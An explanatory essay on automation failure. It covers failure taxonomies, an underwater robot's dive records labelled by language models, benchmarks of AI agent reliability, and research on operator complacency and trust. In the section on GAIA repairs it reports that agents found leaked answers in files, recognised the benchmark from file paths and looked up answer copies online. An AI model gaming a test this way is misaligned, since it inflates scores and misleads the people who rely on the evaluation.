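A single automation failure can fit more than one category. Skraaning and Jamieson were wary of broadening the idea of automation failure until it included every bad outcome, which is a good reason to limit what counts as a failure. But in their reply, they placed the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam under two headings. The automatic throttle had reduced power as if for touchdown while the autopilot held the flight path, and the aircraft stalled. They treated the crash as a systemic failure because the automation was working outside the conditions it was designed for, and as an interaction breakdown because the automation had entered a mode the crew did not expect.

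### Limitations and malfunctions

Roberts, who studies driving automation, distinguished failures caused by a system's limitations from those caused by malfunctions. In her account, limitations are known in advance, so when heavy rain hides the lane markings, for example, the car warns the driver to take over. Neither the driver nor the designer foresees a malfunction, and it often comes without warning. She noted that SAE International's definition counts only malfunctions as failures, and argued that it should include limitations because the driver loses the automation's help either way.

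This resembles the distinction between changing conditions and malfunctions but divides the cases differently. Roberts counts poorly marked lanes that lead a car off course as a malfunction. Under the prevention question, they would count as a change in operating conditions, because fresh paint would have kept the car on the road and no part needed repair. Her distinction depends mainly on whether the designers foresaw the problem, which also determines whether the car can give a warning.

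One distinction helps drivers, who need to know whether a warning will come, and the other helps engineers, who need to know whether to repair the car or restrict where it drives. Using the same word for both can mislead a driver, who may hear that "malfunctions" are rare without realising that the engineer is leaving out failures caused by faded lane markings.

Roberts then matched her distinction to Skraaning and Jamieson's categories, treating limitations as elementary failures and silent malfunctions as systemic ones. The match is poor because Skraaning and Jamieson count broken hardware as an elementary failure, and hardware may break without warning.

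### Four other classes

Van Paassen and colleagues started from a theory of human error that uses Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into practised skills, the use of rules, and reasoning from knowledge. They say automation has counterparts to skills and rules but little that resembles reasoning from knowledge. MCAS, the program involved in the 737 MAX crashes, applied its rule correctly to a false sensor reading. A person who saw the aircraft climbing and accelerating normally would have concluded that the sensor was wrong.

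One proposed classification divides failures into four classes. Basic failures involve broken parts, lost power or errors in handling data. In design failures, the automation works as programmed but its action defeats the user's purpose. For instance, when a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the loss of pressure made the cockpit door open automatically, as intended, but it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Coordination failures happen when people cannot follow or control what the automation is doing. Systemic failures arise when several automated functions interfere with one another or demand an operator's attention at the same time.

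Skraaning and Jamieson found these classes intuitive but thought that coordination and systemic failures were only loosely connected to Rasmussen's theory. The classes highlight design failures, which are easy to miss when the main question is whether anything broke. But they have no separate category for random sensor noise or for a future that nobody could predict.

Applied to the three cases, neither scheme produces a neat answer.

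| Case | Necessary causes | Skraaning and Jamieson's categories | Classes of van Paassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander (probable cause) | A false signal, and software that stored it | Systemic | Basic and design |
| San Francisco blackout | A power cut, slow answers, and software that waited for them | Systemic, with an organisational slip | Design and coordination |
| Airbus A320 (suspected cause) | Corrupted data, and software that let them affect the controls | Elementary or systemic | Basic and design |

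The schemes differ more in their labels than in their accounts of what happened. A reader can work out both labels for the Mars loss from its necessary causes, but cannot tell from the label "systemic" alone that adding one missing line of code would have prevented it.

### 445 dives by an underwater robot

Most of these arguments rest on a few famous accidents. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, a 2026 study by Thierauf and Scheutz, uses a much larger set of ordinary failures. Sentry is an uncrewed robot that surveys the deep sea, usually for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Its operators write a short account of each dive, and Thierauf and Scheutz examined 445 of these accounts, covering about 5,400 hours and 12,000 kilometres.

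| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 253 | 57% |
| A departure from the plan, but Sentry completed the mission | 168 | 38% |
| Operators or the robot ended the mission early | 24 | 5% |

Sentry was 95% reliable if only abandoned missions count as failures, and 57% reliable if every departure from the plan counts. The robot's software or its operators often dealt with a problem before it ruined the dive.

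The study describes each failure by its cause, condition and effect. The cause is hardware, software, the environment or a human mistake. The condition is when the failure happens, such as constantly or intermittently, and before, during or after some other event. The effect is an abandoned mission, a departure from the expected behaviour, or gradual wear that does not yet show. Separating these answers part of Endsley's complaint, since causes and effects are no longer alternative categories in the same list.

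The condition can also correct a mistaken diagnosis. Suppose a sensor always stops working in the middle of a dive, when the robot is deep. The cause could be water pressure, or somebody may have set the sensor to switch off after a fixed time. If it was set that way, it would also stop in shallow water, and a stronger casing would be a waste of money. Thierauf and Scheutz caution that written accounts alone rarely settle such questions, because readers can't test the robot while it is failing.

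Hardware was the most common of the four causes of failure, which is unsurprising for a machine under great pressure. It did not account for a majority, so its share was between 25% and 50%. A monitoring program that checked only for broken hardware would have missed at least half of the failures. More than one in five failures were constant, and the rest came and went.

Even a routine dive can be hard to classify. On dive 510, Sentry carried a methane sensor on one side, and at speeds above 0.6 metres per second the sensor's drag made the robot wander off course. The problem could be attributed to the hardware, though the sensor wasn't broken, to the person who decided where to attach it, to the water that caused the drag, or to steering software that might have compensated if it were better. The operators solved the problem by limiting Sentry's speed on later surveys, but this didn't establish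 which of the four causes was responsible.

Thierauf and Scheutz used two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to classify the accounts. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 classifications (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 themselves.

Overall agreement was low partly because each classification involved several steps and the models had to agree on all of them. With five independent steps, 93% agreement on each would give only about 70% agreement overall. The models also differed over what counts as a failure. When they disagreed about a dive's outcome, GPT-4o always called it a failure, while Claude called it a success because the robot had recovered. The researchers then had Claude identify which successes included a departure from the plan, and counted those as failures.

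Both models can agree on a wrong label. The researchers reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, so they were unlikely to notice when both made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found this weakness in separately written programs, and language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes too. Thierauf and Scheutz report that the overall distribution of causes was broadly similar whichever model did the labelling. That makes the distribution more credible, but it is only weak evidence that any single dive was labelled correctly.

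Labelling one cause per dive also hides how failures spread. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that errors in underwater robots rarely stay in one layer. A wrong position estimate can lead to a bad plan, which can make the controls unstable. An investigator could classify the same failure as a sensing problem or a control problem, depending on whether they look at the start or the end of the sequence.

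### What a classification by cause can do

Going through a list of causes one by one helps engineers find repairs they might have overlooked. After the blackout, a company that thought only about software might have improved how its cars cross dark junctions without asking whether it had enough staff for the next surge of requests, which could come from a flood or a big football match.

It also helps investigators who disagree about whether the Mars loss was a noise problem or a software problem, because they can compare what each repair would have achieved. Clearing the stored value would have protected the lander from a false signal of any length at leg deployment, whereas damping the jolt would have worked only if the remaining signals were short enough.

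Necessary causes cannot be divided into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose that of 100 failures, 60 required a software fault, 70 required bad weather, and 30 of these required both. Correcting the software would have prevented 60 failures, and avoiding bad weather would have prevented 70. Doing both would have prevented 100, not 130. A chart that gives each failure one cause has to count each of those 30 under either software or weather, which can make the other problem look much smaller than it is.

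Asking which single change would have prevented a failure can yield no answer, even when the failure plainly had causes. If a car has a dead battery and a fallen tree blocks its only way out, neither replacing the battery nor clearing the tree would have been enough on its own to get the car out. Investigators then have to look for combinations of changes, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten possible changes make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

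The cause also doesn't determine who is to blame. The traffic jam would not have happened without the remote assistants' slow answers, but the assistants did not decide how many of them would be on duty. And an operator may have no time to find the cause during an emergency. A pilot whose aircraft pitches down has to regain control first, whether a cosmic ray or a typing error caused it.

Finally, a repair that would have prevented one failure might not have saved the mission. While investigating the Mars Polar Lander, JPL found a second software error, which would have kept the lander from switching to its backup receiver if the main one had failed during the descent. In that case, even if the engines had worked and the lander had landed safely, it would have been unable to receive commands.

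## Measuring causes of failure separately in AI agents

Researchers who test AI agents can repeat a failed task with one thing changed, such as the wording of the request, and see whether the agent still fails. JPL's engineers could not check their diagnosis in a similar way, by landing the Mars Polar Lander again without the false signal. Most tests of AI agents, however, run each task once and report the share of tasks that the agent completed.

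### What one success rate hides

Suppose three agents each succeed on 90% of their runs. Agent A always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, say those with spreadsheets. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any run of any task. Agent C fails only when a tool it uses, such as a search engine, returns an error, which happens at random on 10% of runs.

| Agent | Success rate | Tasks solved in all five of five runs | Success rate if the tools never fail |
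|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 59% | 90% |
| C | 90% | 59% | 100% |

Running each task five times separates A from B, since B has only a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of solving a task all five times. Repetition doesn't separate B from C, so testers also have to control the tools. Knowing the cause of failure helps the agents' owners choose a remedy. A's owner can avoid giving it spreadsheets and C's owner can buy a backup search engine, but neither step would help B.

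### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran tests of this kind on agents built from 15 language models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. They took 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each with one correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

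They varied one thing at a time.

- **Repeated runs.** Each agent did every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models kept their default settings.
- **Reworded instructions.** GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each request in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of a real user.
- **Altered interfaces.** Tools returned the same information in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" where the agent would normally get "14:00:00".
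- **Injected tool faults.** A program made some tool calls fail, mostly with timeouts and server errors.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount. The researchers used all this to calculate twelve measures in four groups, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

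### Which causes the tests cover

The repeated runs mainly measure noise, because the task and settings stay the same, but the results are also affected by some other variation. GAIA agents browse the live web, where a page can change between runs, and the customer in τ-bench is a program that may phrase things differently each time.

Rewording and altered interfaces are changes in operating conditions. The injected faults are malfunctions of the agent's tools, not of the agent itself. About 90% of them were obvious, such as a timeout or a refused connection. The rest were truncated, garbled or empty responses. No tool returned a complete and plausible wrong answer, which would have been a harder test.

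*ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes a similar three-way split between repeated runs, reworded instructions and infrastructure faults.

None of the measures is designed to detect malfunctions in the agent's own software, although the researchers came across such a malfunction. A missing piece of code made their GAIA agent fail on every task with an Excel file. A fault like that lowers the success rate but leaves the consistency score high, because the agent fails those tasks every time.

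The effect of erratic partners is largely unmeasured. One safety check was whether the agent gave in to customers who made false claims or threatened to complain, but no test varied only the customer's behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks and suggested studying teams of agents in future work.

The study did not test the effect of an unpredictable future. Every GAIA question already has an answer, and every τ-bench task has a correct final state of the database. The study uses "predictability" to mean whether an agent's confidence matches its success.

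### Scoring consistency

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. The variance of a result that is either success or failure is p(1 − p), which is largest, at ¼, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The study's outcome consistency is the average of this over all T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

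A task that the agent always completes scores 1. With p = 0.9 the score is 0.8², or 0.64, and with p = 0.5 it is 0.

A task that the agent never completes also scores 1 for consistency, because the agent fails every time. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of the questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 equalled the highest among the 15 agents. The score is useful for finding noise only when read alongside the success rate.

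Five runs are also too few to measure p well. If an agent's true p is 0.5, all five runs agree 2 times in 32, which gives a score of 1. They split four to one 10 times in 32, for a score of 0.36, and three to two 20 times in 32, for a score of 0.04. The average score is therefore 0.2, when the correct score is 0. For a true p of 0.9, the average is 0.71, when the correct score is 0.64. The published scores therefore make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

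An earlier version of the study made a much larger error in the opposite direction. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online dashboard, the original formula overestimated the variance, which gave a negative score to every task on which the five runs disagreed. The software then set those scores to zero, so a task with four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers independently noticed the mistake.

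*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the earlier version, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The corrected range is 55% to 87%, averaged over both benchmarks. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers also added models and repaired their GAIA software.

Those repairs dealt with a different problem: agents could find the answers to GAIA. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open. File paths contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell which test it was taking. Many agents also went to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common sites. An agent that looks up the answer will be right every time, so these leaks could have inflated both accuracy and consistency.

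### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues calculated overall reliability as the equally weighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They reported safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Across both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% and their reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

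The two scales differ, so a smaller rise on one doesn't prove much. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removed. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google has the scores needed to do this for two pairs of models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, released 11 months apart, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, released 13 months apart.

| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Cut in failure rate | Reliability | Cut in shortfall from 1 |
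|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 50% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 18% |
| 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 37% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 26% |
| 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 61% | 0.74 to 0.84 | 38% |
| 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 53% | 0.72 to 0.86 | 50% |

Reliability lagged in all four comparisons, though only slightly in the last. This fits the study's finding that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On GAIA, the researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than the models they replaced.

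The weighting of the consistency score affects the size of the lag. A third of the score depends on whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order on each run, and another third on whether it uses the same amount of time and money. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more consistent results than 2.5 Pro (0.83 against 0.73) but varied the order of its steps more. If consistency counted only results, overall reliability would have risen by 0.07 between the two models instead of 0.04.

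An agent that reaches the right answer by a different route each time has not failed a user who only wants the answer, but the order of its steps may matter to someone who has to audit its work. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. An outside reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, wanted more guidance on how to weight the measures in the overall score. The reviewer also pointed out that if some measures rise and fall together, the score counts the same property twice.

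Two benchmarks are limited evidence for a claim about agents in general. GPT-5.5's reliability was 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. That difference is more than half the difference between the best and worst of the 15 agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

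### Tool faults and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues calculated each robustness score by dividing an agent's accuracy under the changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, capping the result at 1. Averaged over the 15 agents and both benchmarks, the score was 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for altered interfaces and 0.86 for reworded instructions. They call this counterintuitive because the agents handled real technical failures well but did worse when a request was casually worded.

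One reason is that the fault test was much milder. The program that injected the faults picked 20% of tool calls, but then retried each one itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so in the published pseudocode only about 2% of tool calls reached the agent as faults.

The scores don't show that agents handle a fault better than a rewording, because most runs in the fault test may not have contained a fault, while rewording changed every task. An agent that makes ten tool calls per task would meet at least one fault on about 19% of tasks, so it would score about 0.81 even if it failed every task with a fault. With five calls per task, that score would be about 0.90.

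Scores this close to 1 also make it hard to tell agents apart. Ten of the 15 scored 0.98 or more for tool faults. The researchers acknowledge these ceiling effects and say that their altered interfaces were only a small sample of the changes that happen in practice, where companies move databases and replace whole versions of their software.

The rewording test also has a weakness, because a rewording can change the task. One question in the study asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of GPT-4o's versions mentions France and then asks for the population of Paris, which leaves the agent little to work out. A rewording that accidentally dropped a detail would make a task harder, and any resulting failure would wrongly count against the agent.

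Still, the large differences between agents suggest that some of the effect is real. On GAIA, the scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, although the same procedure produced every agent's requests. The effect was smaller on τ-bench for most of the leading models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer service agent has only a few possible actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, whereas a GAIA agent that misreads a question may start a completely different search.

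### Confidence

Rabanser and colleagues measured the agents' calibration, or how closely their confidence matched their success rate. But an agent could be well calibrated just by reporting its overall success rate as its confidence on every task, as Ana did with her daily 30% chance of rain. That would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

The study therefore also measures discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that assigns confidence at random scores 0.5. On GAIA, the newer Gemini models were better than the older ones at estimating how often they succeed, but no better at picking out their failures. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, calibration improved from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. For the Pro models, calibration rose from 0.71 to 0.79 and discrimination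 fell from 0.75 to 0.72.

The researchers report that discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, except in Google's models, where the score fell from 0.67 to 0.57 for Pro and stayed near 0.5 for Flash. These figures are uncertain because they rest on few failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 82% accurate over five runs of 26 tasks, so it failed about 23 times, probably often on the same tasks.

The overall reliability score uses the Brier score, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, instead of either of these measures. This version goes up with accuracy. An agent that always reports its average success rate, a, would score 1 − a(1 − a). That would be 0.75 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on GAIA and 0.82 with 3.1 Pro's, but the models scored 0.71 and 0.78. The whole improvement could therefore have come from greater accuracy, and both models would have scored higher by always reporting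 their average success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence only after it had finished, so nobody could have used the ratings as a warning before it started. They chose self-reports because most users of commercial models can't access the models' internal probabilities. The PREreview reviewer objected that the wording of the question can influence the answer.

### Newer models

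The researchers give reasons why their conclusion might be wrong. In their blog post, they calculated that agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the trend at the time stayed linear. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that reliability would stop mattering as a separate problem if agents were accurate enough. They put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work, while the most accurate agent in the final study reached 80%.

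The newest model in that study dates from May 2026, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. Princeton University has also paused adding new models to its main leaderboard, according to its *HAL* page.

Toloka, which supplies data for training and testing AI, ran 18 models five times each on routine business tasks for *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. GPT-5.5 came first, solving 52% of the tasks in all five runs and about 60% on the most generous scoring. If that scoring counts a task as solved when any of the five runs succeeds, GPT-5.5 failed every time on about 40% of the tasks and had mixed results on only about 8%. Most of its failures would then have a cause other than noise, and running it again would seldom help.

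Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard compares newer models on 122 long professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. The gap between the highest and lowest is four tasks, which chance could easily produce. The leaderboard gives only one pass rate for each model, so these agents could differ as much as A, B and C without their scores showing it.

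## How operators respond when reliable automation fails

A person supervising an AI agent that fails at half its tasks soon learns to check its work. If the agent fails at only one task in 10,000, the supervisor faces far fewer failures but is less likely to notice one. Researchers call this problem complacency, which means checking automation less than its failures warrant.

### Why rare failures are hard to catch

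Operators get little practice with rare failures. Someone who uses an aid 20 times a day will see two or three failures a day if the aid is 87.5% reliable, but only about one every 500 days if it is 99.99% reliable. Each failure may also be completely different from the previous one.

Checking also finds fewer failures for the time it takes. If each check takes 10 seconds, the operator spends 80 seconds on checks for every failure found with the first of the two aids, and nearly 28 hours with the second. Most operators have other work to do, and employers often buy automation to free them for it.

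Operators' skills can also fade, some more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising failed instruments. Pilots need these mental skills when automation fails.

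### Complacency in the laboratory

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known complacency experiments in 1993. Forty people used a simple flight simulator, and most of them had to steer and manage the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines for malfunctions. The automation missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants its reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People caught about 82% of the missed malfunctions when reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant.

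People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the malfunctions, whether or not the automation's reliability changed, so the malfunctions were easy enough to see. Participants with other tasks missed them because they were looking elsewhere, and automation with constant reliability gave them little reason to check the engines.

Even the more reliable automation in those experiments missed one malfunction in eight, which no airline would accept. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies that used more realistic reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would catch a single failure over three sessions.

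Automation as reliable as real systems severely impaired people's monitoring, and they did worst on the displays that required the most thought. They also got worse with practice, which usually improves performance. Each uneventful session gave them further evidence that checking was a waste of time.

Bailey and Scerbo found that as reliability rose, trust went up and monitoring got worse. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, had a closely matching design and found that people who reported more trust in automation, and more frequent use of it, were worse monitors overall. Trust may make people miss failures, but missing failures may also preserve their trust, since a failure they don't notice gives them no reason to trust the machine less.

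An experiment published in 2023 by Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues supports the second explanation. Seventy-three people spent 40 minutes supervising three automated searches that were always right except for one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% noticed the miss, while 67% noticed the false alarm. Trust fell among people who noticed the failures and rose among those who didn't.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of weighing the evidence. A biased operator may act on wrong advice, or do nothing because the aid gave no warning. The review also concludes that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome complacency.

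Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even an operator who monitors as well as possible will miss some. For example, an operator who has time to check a gauge only once every 20 seconds will miss half of the failures that show for 10 seconds. To show complacency, researchers have to compare how often operators check with how often they should, given their other work. A low detection rate still shows that the operator is a poor backup for the automation, whether or not complacency is the cause.

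### Compliance and reliance

So far, reliance has meant acting on automation's advice or leaving it in control. For alarms, researchers often use the word more narrowly. Wickens and Colcombe adopt Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. A nurse complies with a patient monitor by hurrying to the patient whenever it sounds, and relies on it by doing paperwork while it is quiet.

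False alarms and misses should do different kinds of damage. People learn from false alarms to respond slowly or not at all, which is called the cry-wolf effect, and they learn from misses to keep checking for themselves, which leaves less time for other work.

Silence can be especially misleading if the alarm has failed too. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Its satellite antenna cable had come loose more than 30 hours earlier, and the receiver had switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. An alarm was supposed to sound if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own estimate. Both positions were now estimated from the same speed and heading readings, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent. The officers relied on the alarm without knowing that it could no longer detect that the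 ship was off course.

In practice the two effects partly overlap. In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's experiment, students watched a gauge while doing another task. An aid that often missed failures reduced only reliance, while one that gave many false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and did more harm to overall performance. This may be because a false alarm is hard to overlook and so damages the aid's whole reputation, whereas a busy person may never notice a miss.

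The cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe had a more favourable result for false alarms. With the lower alert threshold, student pilots complied less with alerts but did better at their other task, keeping a cursor on target. This fits the idea that pilots who expect few misses can safely look away from the traffic display. However, the two thresholds were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

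Operators can also check the evidence before deciding whether to believe the automation. Schuler's dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), includes a meta-analysis of this cross-checking. People more often complied with alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms were true (a regression slope of 0.74), and more often relied on silences without checking when a larger share of silences were correct (0.89). Cross-checking fell as these shares rose, with slopes of −0.52 for alarms and −0.90 for silences. The steeper slope for silences suggests that people were more sensitive to misses than to false alarms, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

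Only 1% of alarms from the rare-event detector described earlier were true, while its silences were wrong only about once in a million. Operators who adapted to both rates would check most alarms before acting and almost never check a silence. This would be the right choice nearly every time, but because they rarely checked silences, they would also miss the one event that the detector missed.

Schuler also ran an experiment with 125 people, 25 in each of five conditions. Participants adjusted separately to the accuracy of alarms and of silences, and their behaviour moved towards a calculated optimum. In further work, people accepted being less accurate at spotting threats so that they could spend more time on another task. Apparent inattention may therefore be a deliberate trade-off. But these participants had feedback after each trial and could see when a silence had been wrong. Outside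 the laboratory, an operator may not find out about a miss for months.

### Is there a minimum useful reliability?

An unreliable aid can be worse than none. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 20 studies of automated diagnostic aids and found that people with an aid below about 70% reliability did worse than people without one. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75% and point out that people may keep relying on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

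The 75% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35. If danger is present half the time and the alarm threshold is neutral, a detector is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With a d′ of 1.35, that probability is Φ(0.675), or 0.75.

An aid this weak still contains useful information. Take a person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time alone. If the person's errors and the aid's are independent, the best way of combining their evidence gives

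d′ = √(2² + 1.35²) ≈ 2.41

That is an accuracy of about 89%, better than the person or the aid alone. But if the person adopts the aid's answer half of the time, accuracy falls to about 80%, and the weak aid does harm because of how the person uses it. The aid can also take up time and attention that the person needs for the task.

The accuracy an aid needs before it helps may vary with the user and the task. An aid that is right 65% of the time could help someone who would otherwise be guessing, while one that is right 90% of the time could hinder an expert who is right 99% of the time. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when danger is rare, because even an alarm that never sounds is then nearly always right. Later work has not settled the threshold. Schuler's meta-analysis describes how people's behaviour changes with an aid's accuracy, but not the accuracy at which the aid begins to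 improve their results.

Highly reliable automation is far above the threshold on average but may fall below it in rare conditions, such as snow. Operators might then do better without the automation, but those who have learned to depend on it in ordinary weather may not switch it off in time.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers use "degree of automation" to describe how much of a job a system does. A system for air traffic controllers might show where the aircraft are, warn that two will come too close, recommend a turn, or order the turn itself. The degree of automation rises as the system takes over later stages of the work and as it needs less human approval.

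In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found that people performed better and had less work with a higher degree of automation, as long as everything functioned. When the automation failed, those with more of it performed worse and had less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what was happening and what was likely to happen next. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions.

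Even if the claim is right, more automation may still be the better choice. Suppose a plant carries out a million operations, and its automation fails in 100 of them. With less automation, operators make 1,000 routine errors but catch 90 of the failures. With more, they make 200 routine errors but catch only 50 of the failures.

| | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | 1,000 | 200 |
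| Failures that nobody catches | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 1,010 | 250 |

The operators handle failures much worse with more automation, but total errors fall by three quarters. The plant would do better with less automation only if an uncaught failure were more than 20 times as bad as a routine error. That is unlikely in an office but could easily be true in a nuclear plant.

### The nuclear simulator study

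Few of the studies in the meta-analysis tested professionals doing realistic work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews of three followed procedures using a computer system at four degrees of automation, one of which was manual. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the ideal response was to close another valve to stop the loss of coolant.

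The degree of automation had no significant effect on how well crews handled the failure or on their workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work. They had already asked, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, why design advice depended so heavily on a model of questionable predictive value.

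In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues gave five reasons to doubt that the experiment was a fair test.

- The valve failed, but the computer system helping the crew did not. A more automated aid that keeps working might well help people deal with a broken valve.
- The test of situation awareness asked crews which plant measurements were important. Someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
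- The crews themselves reported more trouble staying in touch with the process at higher degrees of automation, and the study gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off.

Mica Endsley accepted the last four objections but rejected the first because she thought the stuck valve was typical of many automation failures. She added that a stuck valve would hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario. She also argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that don't find it do not refute it. Finally, she cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58% of them, she judged, the crew had lost track of the situation.

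In their rejoinder, the two researchers denied that the crews had little else to do or found the task easy. Some crews never worked out the solution, and others found it in one scenario but were slow to apply it in the next. They had also reanalysed their results with two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power to 94%. They still found no effect on response time or performance (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). They suggested that the crews' complaints might reflect unfamiliarity with a new system.

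The reanalysis is a good answer to the complaint about the small number of crews. With only eight, a simple comparison between two degrees of automation would probably miss any difference smaller than the standard deviation of that difference across crews. Surprise is harder to restore, because each crew can encounter its first stuck valve only once. Endsley's accident figures leave out the flights on which more automation prevented an accident, so they cannot show whether more automation raises or lowers the overall risk.

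The first objection, about what failed, matters most here. The simulator study is decent evidence that more automation does not stop skilled crews from dealing with a fault in the plant, but it is much weaker evidence about what they would do if the computer system gave them a wrong instruction. Wickens and colleagues themselves regard the effect's relevance to complex workplaces as an open question.

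### Trust after a failure

People usually trust automation less after they see it fail, and their trust can stay lower after the fault is gone. John Lee and Neville Moray showed in 1992 that people running a simulated factory lost trust when a fault appeared and regained it over later runs. Other experiments have found that one failure generally lowers trust more than one success raises it.

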